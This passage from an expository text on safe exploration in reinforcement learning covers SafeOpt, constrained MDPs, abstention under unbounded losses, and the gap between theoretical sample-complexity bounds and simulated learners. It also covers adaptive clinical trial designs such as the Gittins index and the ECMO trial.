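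Each step is as long as the safety margin at the last dose divided by the assumed rate of change, so the steps get shorter as the success rate approaches the threshold. They also take longer, because the hospital has to estimate each rate to within a fraction of the margin, and the number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

SafeOpt, which Sui and others introduced in 2015, automates this kind of search. It models performance as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted performance and a margin of error, with smaller margins for settings close to those already tested. SafeOpt treats a setting as safe if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. It narrows the safe settings to those that might be the best and those whose results might extend the safe set, then tests the one with the most uncertain performance.

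If the smoothness assumptions hold, SafeOpt tests only safe settings with high probability, and after a finite number of tests it finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. As with R-max, there is only a finite amount to learn, so SafeOpt can stop once it has estimated every relevant setting to within a chosen accuracy. But it may miss the best setting. For example, if the best dose is 80 mg but all doses between 60 and 70 mg are unsafe, a search that starts below 60 mg will stay there.

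The guarantee fails if performance changes faster than the learner assumes. In the example, if the success rate can fall by 0.02 per mg instead of 0.01, the rate at 40 mg may be only 0.3. The hospital can't detect this error from the results at 20 mg, so it discovers the error by harming patients. Assuming too high a rate of change is safer, but the learner must then make every step smaller.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real four-rotor drone. They started with a controller that was stable but performed poorly, and let the algorithm choose new parameters for each test. They set a minimum performance instead of measuring stability directly, reasoning that an unstable controller usually performs much worse over a long enough test. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which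 has no such threshold, often tries unstable controllers early on.

Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the explicit limit on the rate of change, because users would have to tune it, and derived the safe set directly from the Gaussian process. Their method still assumes smoothness, because the model's kernel function determines how quickly performance can change between nearby settings.

In the reported experiment, the drone learned its controller without any failures. This is good evidence that the method can work on a physical system, but not much evidence about rare failures. If each flight independently had a 3 percent chance of failing, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 100 flights.

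Their confidence intervals were also fairly narrow, extending two standard deviations on each side. If the model is exactly right, a setting at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe, so about one violation is expected in every 44 such tests. A guarantee for a whole run requires wider intervals. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives at least 2.8 standard deviations for δ = 0.05, and more as the learner collects data.

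### Limits on expected harm

In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit. Suppose a treatment involves ten decisions, each of which may cause a complication, and the hospital accepts at most 2 expected complications per patient. If the most cautious policy causes 1.5 expected complications, the safety margin ζ is 0.5.

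Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, bound the number of episodes a learner needs before it can return a policy within ε of the best one that respects the limit. For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number is of the order of

SAH³/ε² if the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all

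up to logarithms. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, the second bound is 400 times the first.

The difference comes from how accurately the learner has to estimate costs. In the first case, the algorithm relaxes the limit by ε/2 while it learns, which leaves room for estimation errors of about the same size. In the second case, it has to tighten the limit by Δ so that the true cost stays below the real limit even if the estimates are slightly wrong. Tightening the limit lowers the reward by at most HΔ/ζ, because a learner could meet the tighter limit by following the most cautious policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise. To keep this loss to at most ε/2, Δ can be at most εζ/(2H).

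For ε = 0.1, Δ is therefore 0.0025, compared with 0.05 in the first case. Estimates 20 times as accurate require 400 times as many episodes. The table gives the bounds for ten states and two actions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Returned policy | Room for error in the cost | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| May exceed the limit by 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 million |
| May not exceed the limit, ζ = 0.5 | 0.0025 | 800 million |
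| May not exceed the limit, ζ = 0.05 | 0.00025 | 80 billion |

The first bound matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, so a constraint that the learner may break slightly adds almost nothing to the number of episodes. The second matches a lower bound that holds even for learners with a simulator. On the hardest problems, a better algorithm could therefore improve either bound only by constant and logarithmic factors.

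Neither bound protects the patients treated while the algorithm is learning. To encourage exploration, the algorithm underestimates how many complications rarely tried actions cause, so it can choose a policy that exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues bound the total violation, but their measure lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Ten patients with 3 expected complications each and ten with 1 each count as no violation, because the average of 2 is within the limit.

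The returned policy has a similar weakness. It is a mixture that randomly picks one of the policies from the learning phase for each new patient. The mixture satisfies the limit on average, but some of the policies in it may violate the limit.

### Keeping every policy within the limit

According to Vignola and colleagues, many methods for constrained MDPs are safe only once they have converged. Methods that keep every policy safe need more information at the start. Liaw and Plaut note that methods with a safe fallback generally assume that a single step can do only limited harm and that the learner knows the safety margin of its fallback.

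These assumptions make exploration possible. Suppose the hospital knows the policy with 1.5 expected complications, and an unknown policy can cause at most ten. If the hospital uses the unknown policy with probability w and the known one otherwise, the expected number of complications is at most 1.5 + 8.5w. This stays within the limit of 2 if w is at most about 1 in 17. If the known policy were below the limit by a margin of only 0.05 instead of 0.5, w could be at most about 1 in 161, and the learner would collect information much more slowly. Liaw and Plaut observe that the bounds for such methods typically grow in inverse proportion to this margin.

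Even here, "safe" means safe on average. One patient in 17 gets the unknown policy and may suffer ten complications, but the combined policy still respects the limit because the hospital evaluates the average before randomly choosing which policy a patient gets. If a complication can be fatal, the hospital would have to set a far lower limit, which would also reduce the margin.

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee of this type for learners that pursue several goals at once. Their algorithm estimates rewards optimistically to explore and costs pessimistically to stay within the limits. With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds a per-episode or per-step limit. After T episodes, the gap to the best safe policy for the user's preference among the goals is of the order of 1/√T.

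How much of this guarantee holds depends on what the learner knows in advance. If it knows a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin, and knows the size of each margin, it commits no violations. If it knows the policy but not the margins, it can estimate them conservatively and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it first has to find a safe policy by trial and error. Li and colleagues limit the total violation in that case to a constant independent of T, but some of the first patients may be at risk.

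A learner can find a safe policy in simulation. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026), a learner trains on many simulated tasks, where constraint violations do no harm, before it faces a new real task. During training, it looks for one policy that is safe in all tasks and a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost any task. On the real task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others, so that every policy it uses satisfies the constraint.

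The method needs on the order of C/ε² real samples, up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how varied the tasks are. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound. C can be far smaller than the number of states and actions, which appears in the bounds for comparable methods without simulated training. An earlier method that does not model the environment needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by 4 under the new bound and by 64 under the earlier one.

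The guarantee depends on the simulated tasks being representative of the real one. It also requires a single policy that satisfies the constraint with some minimum margin in every task. If no starting dose is safe for both children and adults, for example, the method has no safe policy to start from.

Vignola and colleagues study continuous states, such as the position and speed of a robot, where the learner does not know exactly how its actions change the state. They state that without prior knowledge, no policy can count as safe. Their learner therefore starts with a rough model of the environment, a known limit on the model's error, and at least one policy that stays below the cost limit by a fixed margin in every environment within that error. It then draws many possible environments at random and uses only policies that are safe in all of them.

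The proof works if at least one of these environments is close to the real one. This can require drawing an enormous number of environments, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable adds 7 to the exponent, a learner with four variables needs about 4 trillion environments for δ = 0.05. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice and report safe learning in simulations and on real robots. However, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to a learner that uses fewer environments than the theorem requires.

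### Abstaining when losses have no limit

The mixing calculation doesn't work if one bad choice can do unlimited harm, because even a tiny probability of using an unknown policy may be too high. Liaw and Plaut study this case for a learner that has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each new case, the learner either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives an expected reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner learns nothing when it abstains.

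Liaw and Plaut describe each case by n numbers and measure its unfamiliarity by its distance from a central case in which the policy does well. They assume that the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. For example, a treatment program might work well for patients like those in its original data but become less reliable for those who differ.

The first impossibility result shows what can happen if the learner starts without caution. Suppose L = 1 and the expected reward at distance d is 1 − d. The first case has distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Half the time, following the policy loses only 1. But each further possibility adds nearly 1 to the expected loss, because the losses roughly double as their probabilities halve. The expected loss is therefore infinite, and no later gains can offset it.

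When the average distance is infinite, the theorem applies to any algorithm that always follows the policy on the first case. The proof also extends to algorithms that do so with some fixed probability, or that wait a fixed number of steps first. Many standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option once, so they have infinite expected regret in this setting. If cases are rarely far from the centre, as with a normal distribution, the expected loss from the first step is finite.

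The second result is that caution cannot always help. Suppose all cases in a run of T = 1,000 steps lie at distance 1,000, and again L = 1. The policy may earn either 1 in every case or −999 in every case. As in the mirrored environments, the learner has no evidence before its first risky choice. If it never follows the policy, its regret is 1,000 in the first situation. If it follows the policy even once, its regret is at least 999 in the second. Whatever the learner does, its expected regret is about 500 or more in one of the two. In general, regret grows in proportion to T.

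Between these extremes, the learner can explore cases that are not too unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has a trusted region, which contains all cases within ln T of the centre, and it always abstains outside this region. Inside, it divides the cases into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy is harmful there. If each case is described by one number and T = 1,000,000, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 cells of width 0.01.

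The expected regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

ignoring a factor that depends on L and the noise. The first term covers exploration inside the trusted region and the second covers cases outside it, where the learner may abstain although the policy would have worked. For any fixed distribution of cases, the probability in the second term goes to zero, so the regret is sublinear.

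The first term shrinks slowly relative to T. Ignoring constants, for n = 1 it is 1.9 per step after a million steps, which is uninformative because always abstaining loses at most 1 per step. It falls to 0.43 after a billion steps and 0.08 after a trillion. For n = 2, it drops below 1 only after about 10^20 steps.

The second term depends on how often unfamiliar cases occur. Normally distributed cases with variance 5 almost never fall outside a radius of 13.8, which is ln T for a run of a million steps. With a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, about 4.6 percent do. Halving this share requires doubling ln T, which means lengthening the run from a million steps to a trillion. In this bound, the distance from familiar cases has the same role as the safety margin for learners with a bounded fallback. A hospital could estimate the distribution of its patients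 before treating anyone, but it may be unable to measure its safety margin without trying the policy.

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm in simulations with one number per case and up to 500,000 steps. They combined normal and Cauchy distributions with two reward functions. The policy always earned 1 under the first function and 1 minus the distance under the second. They compared the algorithm with learners that always followed the policy or always abstained, and with a standard bandit algorithm with no special caution.

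The standard algorithm did well in three of the four combinations. When cases were normally distributed, extreme ones were too rare to cause serious losses, and when the policy always worked, caution was unnecessary. The standard algorithm failed badly when extreme cases were common and the policy did harm in them. The cautious algorithm performed well in all four combinations. Each result comes from only ten runs with artificial data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Liaw and Plaut present the simulations as an illustration, not as a rigorous test.

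The algorithm also needs the noise level, the length of the run and L as inputs. If the true L is higher than the value supplied, cases inside the trusted region may be far more dangerous than the proof allows. Even with the right L, one mistake in the trusted region can have an expected loss of nearly 14 when L = 1 and the run lasts a million steps, while the best possible gain from a step is 1. For a trillion steps, the region is twice as wide and the limit rises to nearly 28, because the learner has more time to make up for its losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model becomes tolerable in a long enough run, so the model does not cover mistakes that later success cannot repair.

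## Calculated bounds and simulated learners

Most of the bounds so far leave out constants and logarithms. Including them can make the upper bound on errors enormous even for a tiny problem, but simulated learners often do well long before making that many.

### UBEV on five states

Consider UBEV, the optimistic algorithm with a Uniform-PAC guarantee, on an MDP with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps per episode. Each step pays at most 1, so an error of ε = 0.1 is 1 percent of the largest possible return. The leading term of the bound is

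SAH⁴/ε² × min{1 + εS²A, S} = 15 million × min{8.5, 5} = 75 million episodes

In the case that applies here, the proof also multiplies SAH⁴/ε² by 576 × (4 + S), which gives about 78 billion episodes before logarithmic factors. The appendix prints ε instead of ε² in this term, apparently by mistake. With ε, the figure would be 7.8 billion. The lower bound for any algorithm is on the order of 1.5 million episodes, up to an unspecified constant, and applies only when ε is small enough.

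Dann and colleagues simulated an MDP of this size and others with 50 and 200 states. They drew the transition probabilities at random, so that each action usually led to one of a few states. Each reward was zero with probability 0.85 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They gave every algorithm the rewards, set δ and ε to 0.1, and tracked the average return over 10 million episodes.

The bound would allow UBEV to make an ε-error in each of those episodes. In the simulation, UBEV learned significantly faster than a version of UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017. That version differed from UBEV essentially only in having log T in its confidence widths. The published graph shows one run on one random MDP of each size, but Dann and colleagues report similar results with other random seeds.

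Three of the competing algorithms wait for a set amount of data before they change their policy. With the waiting times their proofs require, none would have changed its policy in 10 million episodes, even with only five states. Dann and colleagues therefore cut the waiting times to a thousandth for two of the algorithms and to a millionth for the third. With the shorter waiting times, the algorithms did learn, but their guarantees no longer applied.

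### MERL with ten environments

MERL, which tests a finite list of environments by following the policy they disagree about most, has explicit constants. Take N = 10 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Each exploration phase lasts

d = 10 × ln(8/(0.1 × 0.1)) ≈ 67 steps

The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues limits the number of exploration phases to

2¹⁶ × N / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln²(2⁹ × N / (ε²(1 − γ)²δ₁))

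where δ₁ = δ/(32 × 9 × N^1.5), or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The 9 is the number of size classes into which MERL sorts its disagreements. The first factor is about 6.6 billion and the squared logarithm about 892, so the limit is 5.8 trillion phases.

The proof also allows for failure phases, which are 67-step stretches that begin when MERL is not exploring but its policy is still more than ε below the best. The limit for these is nine times as high, or about 53 trillion. The guaranteed number of ε-errors is therefore

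67 × (5.8 trillion + 53 trillion) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵

A program taking a thousand steps per second would need more than 120,000 years to make as many errors as the bound allows. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is N/(ε²(1 − γ)³), or one million.

Lattimore and colleagues report no simulation, but MERL's elimination rule suggests how it would behave. If MERL always compares the true environment with the one that swaps the two treatments' success rates, each phase adds an average of 0.1 to the evidence against the false one. MERL drops an environment when the total evidence against it after E phases exceeds √(2E ln(E/δ₁)). This would take about 4,100 phases, or 270,000 steps. Even if MERL had to remove nine such environments one after another, it would need only about 2.5 million steps.

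### Where the excess comes from

Part of the difference comes from the worst case. If two environments differ just enough to trigger exploration, the proof guarantees only 0.00125 of evidence per phase, an eightieth of the amount in the example. Removing nine environments at that rate would take about 23 billion steps, so the hardest environments account for a factor of roughly 9,000. The bound is still about 170,000 times larger than that step count, mostly because the proof combines several conservative estimates and allows for errors between exploration phases.

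Such estimates multiply in UBEV's proof. It splits the permitted error ε into three equal parts, one each for rarely visited states, rewards and transitions. Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error, this multiplies the number required by 9. The proof also assumes that the learner has seen each state and action only a quarter as often as expected, which multiplies it by another 4.

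A union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways a proof's assumptions could fail, usually loosens the result less. UBEV needs valid intervals for 150 combinations of state, action and step. With δ = 0.1, this raises the logarithm in its confidence width from about 2.3 to 10.2 and roughly quadruples the number of samples. But one step in the proof covers all 2^S subsets of the S states, which adds 3.4 to the logarithm for 5 states and 139 for 200 states. This is why the bound can grow as S² instead of S.

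A loose constant can harm patients only if it appears in the algorithm itself, where it makes the learner explore too much. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduced the main part of the algorithm's exploration bonus by a factor of √2. The leading term of the regret bound fell by a factor of only 1.25, but measured regret fell by a factor of 1.87.

They also tested MVP, whose regret has the best possible order for every length of run, but with much larger constants. In a standard test with five states and ten steps, where a swimmer must move against a current, MVP's regret was still growing linearly when the simulation ended, while the growth of UCBVI's had clearly slowed. Choosing between the two by the order of their bounds would have meant picking the worse one for this task.

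Even the improved bound for UCBVI exceeds the largest possible regret in runs of this length. With 3 states, 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and δ = 0.05, one lower-order term alone is about 2.9 billion after a million episodes, although regret can't exceed 10 million. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 600 million episodes. In simulations of this size, even the slower version of UCBVI began to show sublinear regret within a million episodes.

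### Bounds that depend on the problem

An instance-dependent bound depends on properties of the actual problem rather than the worst case. One such property is the gap of each wrong action, which is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Some regret bounds grow with the sum of the reciprocals of these gaps. With five states and two wrong actions in each, the sum is 20 if every gap is 0.5. If one gap shrinks to 0.01, the sum rises to 118.

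The reduction can be large. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and earns the same reward, the learner needs to try it there only once. R-max then needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an episode. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10-step episodes, that is 150 steps, or 15 episodes. The leading term of UBEV's bound for the same numbers is 75 million episodes, because that bound also covers random outcomes and transition probabilities that differ from step to step.

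Some learning algorithms do better on easy problems without being told which problems are easy. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes an algorithm whose regret grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes when transitions are deterministic, and it needs no changes for that case. However, the planner has to know that the transitions are deterministic before relying on this lower regret.

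A hospital also can't calculate the gaps from the number of treatments and patient states, and learning them precisely can take as much data as learning the policy. It could assume a minimum gap based on earlier trials, but the bound would then depend on that assumption.

### Predicting how much data a learner needs

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested whether theoretical bounds predict how much data deep reinforcement learning needs. They studied two standard algorithms based on neural networks, DQN and PPO. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a network to estimate the value of each action, and PPO adjusts a policy directly in small steps.

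Researchers built complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 deterministic MDPs, taken from 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 grid worlds. The MDPs had between tens and tens of millions of states, and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. With the full tables, they could compute each bound exactly and recognise when an algorithm had found the best policy. Sample complexity here means the number of steps needed to find that policy with probability at least one half, so it does not measure the harm done during learning. Within 5 million steps, PPO succeeded on 95 of the MDPs and DQN on 117.

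Their own measure is called the "effective horizon", but it has nothing to do with 1/(1 − γ), so the name search depth is used for it here. It comes from a simple planner that tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence, the planner acts at random until the end of the episode, and it averages m such runs to judge the sequence. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. With A actions to choose from, the search depth is the smallest value of

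k + log_A(m)

for which the planner finds the best policy with probability at least one half. With three actions, looking one step ahead and averaging 27 random runs gives a search depth of 1 + 3 = 4. The planner needs T² × A^(search depth) steps in total, which is about 200,000 for episodes of 50 steps.

In 104 of the 155 MDPs, the action that is best when followed by random behaviour is also best when followed by optimal behaviour, so the planner needs to look only one step ahead. PPO succeeded on 80 of those 104 but on only 15 of the other 51.

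The table compares the bounds with the measured sample needs. The correlation shows how well a bound ranks the MDPs that the algorithm solved, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from the measured number.

| Bound based on | PPO: correlation | PPO: typical error | DQN: correlation | DQN: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying nearly all action sequences | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.15 | 55 billion |
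| Time for random actions to cover every state and action | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 | 3.9 million |
| Planning ahead, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Systematic exploration (S × A × T) | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Search depth | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |

The bound for systematic exploration came closest in size but ranked the MDPs poorly by difficulty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers R-max and similar algorithms, whereas PPO and DQN explore at random. A designer therefore can't use a bound for one algorithm to predict which tasks will be harder for another.

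Search depth had the highest correlation for both algorithms. It was also 86 percent accurate at predicting whether PPO would succeed at all, compared with at most 75 percent for the earlier bounds. For DQN, the advantage was negligible, at 86 percent against 85. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of every bound, because the researchers chose each cut-off to fit the same 155 MDPs.

Even this bound can be loose. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate a search depth of at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 184 million steps, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The general worst-case bound is above 10²⁵ steps.

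A planner usually can't compute the search depth in advance, because the calculation requires the full table of the MDP, and anyone with that table could work out the best policy without learning.

### Tests with randomness, images and robot arms

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same MDPs by repeating the previous action with probability 0.25 at each step. Looking one step ahead was still nearly optimal in more than half of them. They also built a learner, SQIRL, that explores at random, estimates values with a neural network and plans only a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the MDPs that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. These results support the explanation beyond deterministic tasks, although they come from the same research group and set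 of games.

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found a clear relation between two hardness measures designed for small MDPs and the performance of four learners that do not store a separate value for every state. Later work is less encouraging about hardness measures in general. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, tested measures designed for small MDPs on grid worlds and on versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. They gave DQN each task in two forms, as an image and as a list of numbers describing the state.

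A single statistical model that included the hardness measures, the type of task and the form of input explained only 9 percent of the variation in DQN's regret. Separate models explained 30 percent for images and 60 percent for lists of numbers. For individual types of task, the share ranged from 42 to 96 percent. In Freeway, only the form of the input was a significant predictor. The MDP is the same for both forms, so a bound calculated from its states and transitions can't capture the effect of the input's form.

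One of the predictors in that study is called "effective horizon", but Conserva and colleagues do not define it, so the result does not necessarily count against search depth. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) examines two other measures, which rely on networks with random weights. One rated a robot arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. The other rated tasks that reward only success as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer to the goal. Both results contradict what is known about these tasks. Search depth uses random actions instead of random networks, so it may not share the problem, but it needs to be tested on robots before it is relied on there.

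### What a planner can use

Whether a bound is useful for planning depends on the problem. For the trial that gave each treatment to 877 patients, the normal approximation requires only about 133 patients per treatment at the same confidence. A hospital may be able to run a trial nearly seven times as large to get a guarantee that does not rely on an approximation. It can't run 78 billion episodes with UBEV or tolerate 4 × 10¹⁵ errors with MERL, so those bounds are useless for planning.

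The bounds may still help a designer decide what to change. Halving an episode from 10 to 5 steps divides UBEV's upper bound by 16 and the lower bound for all algorithms by 8, so both bounds imply that shorter episodes make the hardest problems much easier. Doubling the tolerated error from 0.1 to 0.2 divides both bounds by 4. When the upper and lower bounds scale the same way, the scaling is a property of the problem and not just of one proof.

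Where calculated bounds and simulated learners differ, the bound's exponent on episode length may reflect the choice of guarantee. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) attributes its bounds' strong dependence on episode length mainly to the requirement that the algorithm work at every accuracy level at once. Such a bound doesn't show that episode length matters as much for a learner that needs only one accuracy level.

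Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of advice. They added intermediate rewards to the 33 grid worlds in ways that leave the best policy unchanged, then compared the predicted and actual changes in the number of samples needed across 77 versions. Three of the five bounds do not depend on the rewards, so they predict no change. For search depth, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the bound based on planning ahead without later rewards, it was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

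Search depth poorly predicted how much the new rewards would help. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while assuming that the new rewards made no difference would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. So the bounds gave some indication of which changes would help more, but not of how much. A designer could reasonably use them to choose which changes to try first in a simulation.

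Simulations can also replace an unusable bound with a realistic estimate of typical losses, provided the simulator resembles the real problem. But, as with the drone flights, a few runs give little evidence about rare failures. Drago and colleagues averaged ten runs in their small MDPs and four in the swimming task. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million or more with 95 percent confidence, a designer needs about 3 million runs without a failure.

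## Clinical trials with fixed and adaptive allocation

A conventional clinical trial gives each treatment to a fixed number of patients, chosen in advance so that the trial will probably show which treatment is better. An adaptive trial can assign more patients to the treatment that has done better so far, which keeps regret low. This helps the patients in the trial, but it can leave too few on the weaker treatment to show that it is weaker.

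### The size of a fixed trial

Suppose a trial gives n patients each of our two treatments, with success rates p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. The difference between the observed rates has a standard error of √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n), or √(0.49/n). In a two-sided 5 percent test, the researchers declare a difference if the observed one exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. If the treatments are equally good, this happens in 5 percent of trials. The chance of detecting a real difference is the trial's power. For a power of 80 percent, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

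n = 2.80² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

Hoeffding's inequality gave 877 patients per treatment, compared with 385 from the normal approximation. Most of the difference arises because the normal approximation uses the actual variance of the results, which reduces the requirement to about 502 patients per treatment for estimating both success rates to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. The rest arises from a weaker accuracy requirement, since a trial with 385 patients per group estimates both rates that accurately only about 91 percent of the time.

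This is a finite-sample guarantee like those in the earlier proofs. At most 385 patients get the weaker treatment during the trial, which means about 39 fewer cures, and doctors have an 80 percent chance of getting conclusive evidence of which treatment is better. In the other 20 percent of cases, they may keep using the weaker treatment if it is the established one. The weaker treatment comes out ahead in only about one trial in 400, so nearly all the failures are trials where the better treatment's lead is too small to be conclusive. Lowering the risk of failure to 5 percent requires 637 patients per group.

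The guarantee also depends on the assumed gap. If the true rates are 0.55 and 0.5, the same trial has a power of only about 28 percent.

### The Gittins index

Thompson's method of matching each treatment's share of patients to its probability of being the best was an early form of adaptive allocation. In 1974, Gittins and Jones published the rule with the strongest claim to be best for patients. It solves the bandit problem for a learner that discounts future successes and has a prior for each success rate.

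Their rule gives each treatment a number, now called the Gittins index. The index is defined by a doctor's choice between a treatment with an uncertain success rate and one whose rate is known exactly. It is the known rate at which the doctor would be indifferent between the two, allowing for what the doctor would learn from the uncertain treatment's results. The next patient gets the treatment with the highest index. This rule maximises the expected discounted number of successes if the supply of patients is unlimited and nothing about a treatment changes while it is not in use.

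*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives values of the index for a discount factor of 0.99, or an effective horizon of 100 patients. An untried treatment has an index of 0.870 if every success rate is equally likely beforehand. A treatment that has cured five of ten patients has an index of 0.650, while one that has cured one of three has a higher index, 0.673. The treatment tried on three patients looks worse so far, but the doctor knows less about it and so has more to gain from trying it.

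Each treatment's index depends only on that treatment's results, so the calculation stays manageable with many treatments. Before this theorem, the only general method considered the results of all treatments together, which required an impractical amount of computation for more than two treatments.

### Successes and power in simulated trials

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients, with success rates of 0.3 for the control treatment and 0.5 for the new one. They chose this size to give equal allocation about 80 percent power in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The table gives averages over 10,000 repetitions. The false-positive rates come from separate simulations in which both treatments had a success rate of 0.3.

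| Allocation rule | Patients on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% | 5.2% |
| Thompson's method, modified | 69% | 64.9 | 80% | 6.6% |
| Gittins index with random variation | 71% | 65.5 | 79% | 6.3% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% | 5.3% |
| Highest estimated success rate | 78% | 67.8 | 23% | 4.6% |

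If every patient got the better treatment, the expected number of successes would be 74. The Gittins index comes within four of this and gives 11 more successes than equal allocation, but it has less than half the statistical power.

Despite its low power, the Gittins rule stopped using the better treatment in only 0.35 percent of the simulated trials, compared with 17 percent for the rule that always picks the treatment with the highest estimated success rate. Under the Gittins rule, the trial's patients nearly always benefit, but their doctors usually can't prove to others that the new treatment is better.

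One reason is that the Gittins rule gives the control treatment to only about 19 of the 148 patients. The standard error of the observed difference depends mainly on the smaller group, so it rises from 0.079 to 0.114. In a trial that fixed these group sizes in advance, the larger standard error would reduce the power to about 54 percent.

The rest of the loss arises because the group sizes depend on the results. As with KL-UCB, a treatment with bad early results may get too few later patients to correct its estimate, so the average observed rate for the control treatment was 0.23 instead of 0.3.

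The rules with some randomness keep testing both treatments and lose little power. However, their false-positive rates are above 6 percent, and chance accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of that over 10,000 repetitions, so part of their power comes from a slightly more lenient test. They still achieve about six more successes than equal allocation, which seems worth losing one or two points of power if the test can be corrected.

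Villar and colleagues also propose a compromise for trials with several new treatments. Their "controlled Gittins" rule reserves a fixed share of patients for the control treatment and uses the Gittins index to divide the others among the new treatments. They tested it with 423 patients and four treatments. The control and two of the new treatments had a success rate of 0.3, and the third new treatment had a rate of 0.5.

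| Allocation rule | Expected successes | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 148 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Gittins index | 198 | 43% | 4.8% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182 | 93% | 3.4% |

Here the controlled rule has both more power and more successes than equal allocation. Equal allocation assigns half of the patients to two new treatments that don't work, while the controlled rule moves most of these patients to the one that does. With only two treatments, there is no third group to take patients from, so this gain isn't possible.

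Despite these results, *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* states that no clinical trial was known to have used the bandit models. One obstacle is that the Gittins rule needs each patient's result before the next patient arrives. If the result takes a year, hundreds of patients may enter the trial in the meantime. The rule is also deterministic, so a doctor who can work out the next assignment might use it to choose which patient to enrol.

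### A trial with one control patient

Doctors have used simpler adaptive rules on patients, most famously in a University of Michigan trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). An ECMO machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, so that the lungs can rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, compared ECMO with conventional ventilation in newborns whose estimated risk of dying was at least 80 percent. They wanted a randomised comparison but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the babies.

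The statisticians used randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. They draw a ball to choose a baby's treatment, then put the ball back. They add an ECMO ball if a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball if a baby dies on ECMO or survives on conventional treatment. Once they have added ten balls of one type, they stop randomising and give every later baby the treatment that has done better.

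The number ten came from a finite-sample guarantee. If the better treatment saves at least 80 percent of babies and the other's survival rate is at least 40 percentage points lower, the rule selects the better one with at least 95 percent probability.

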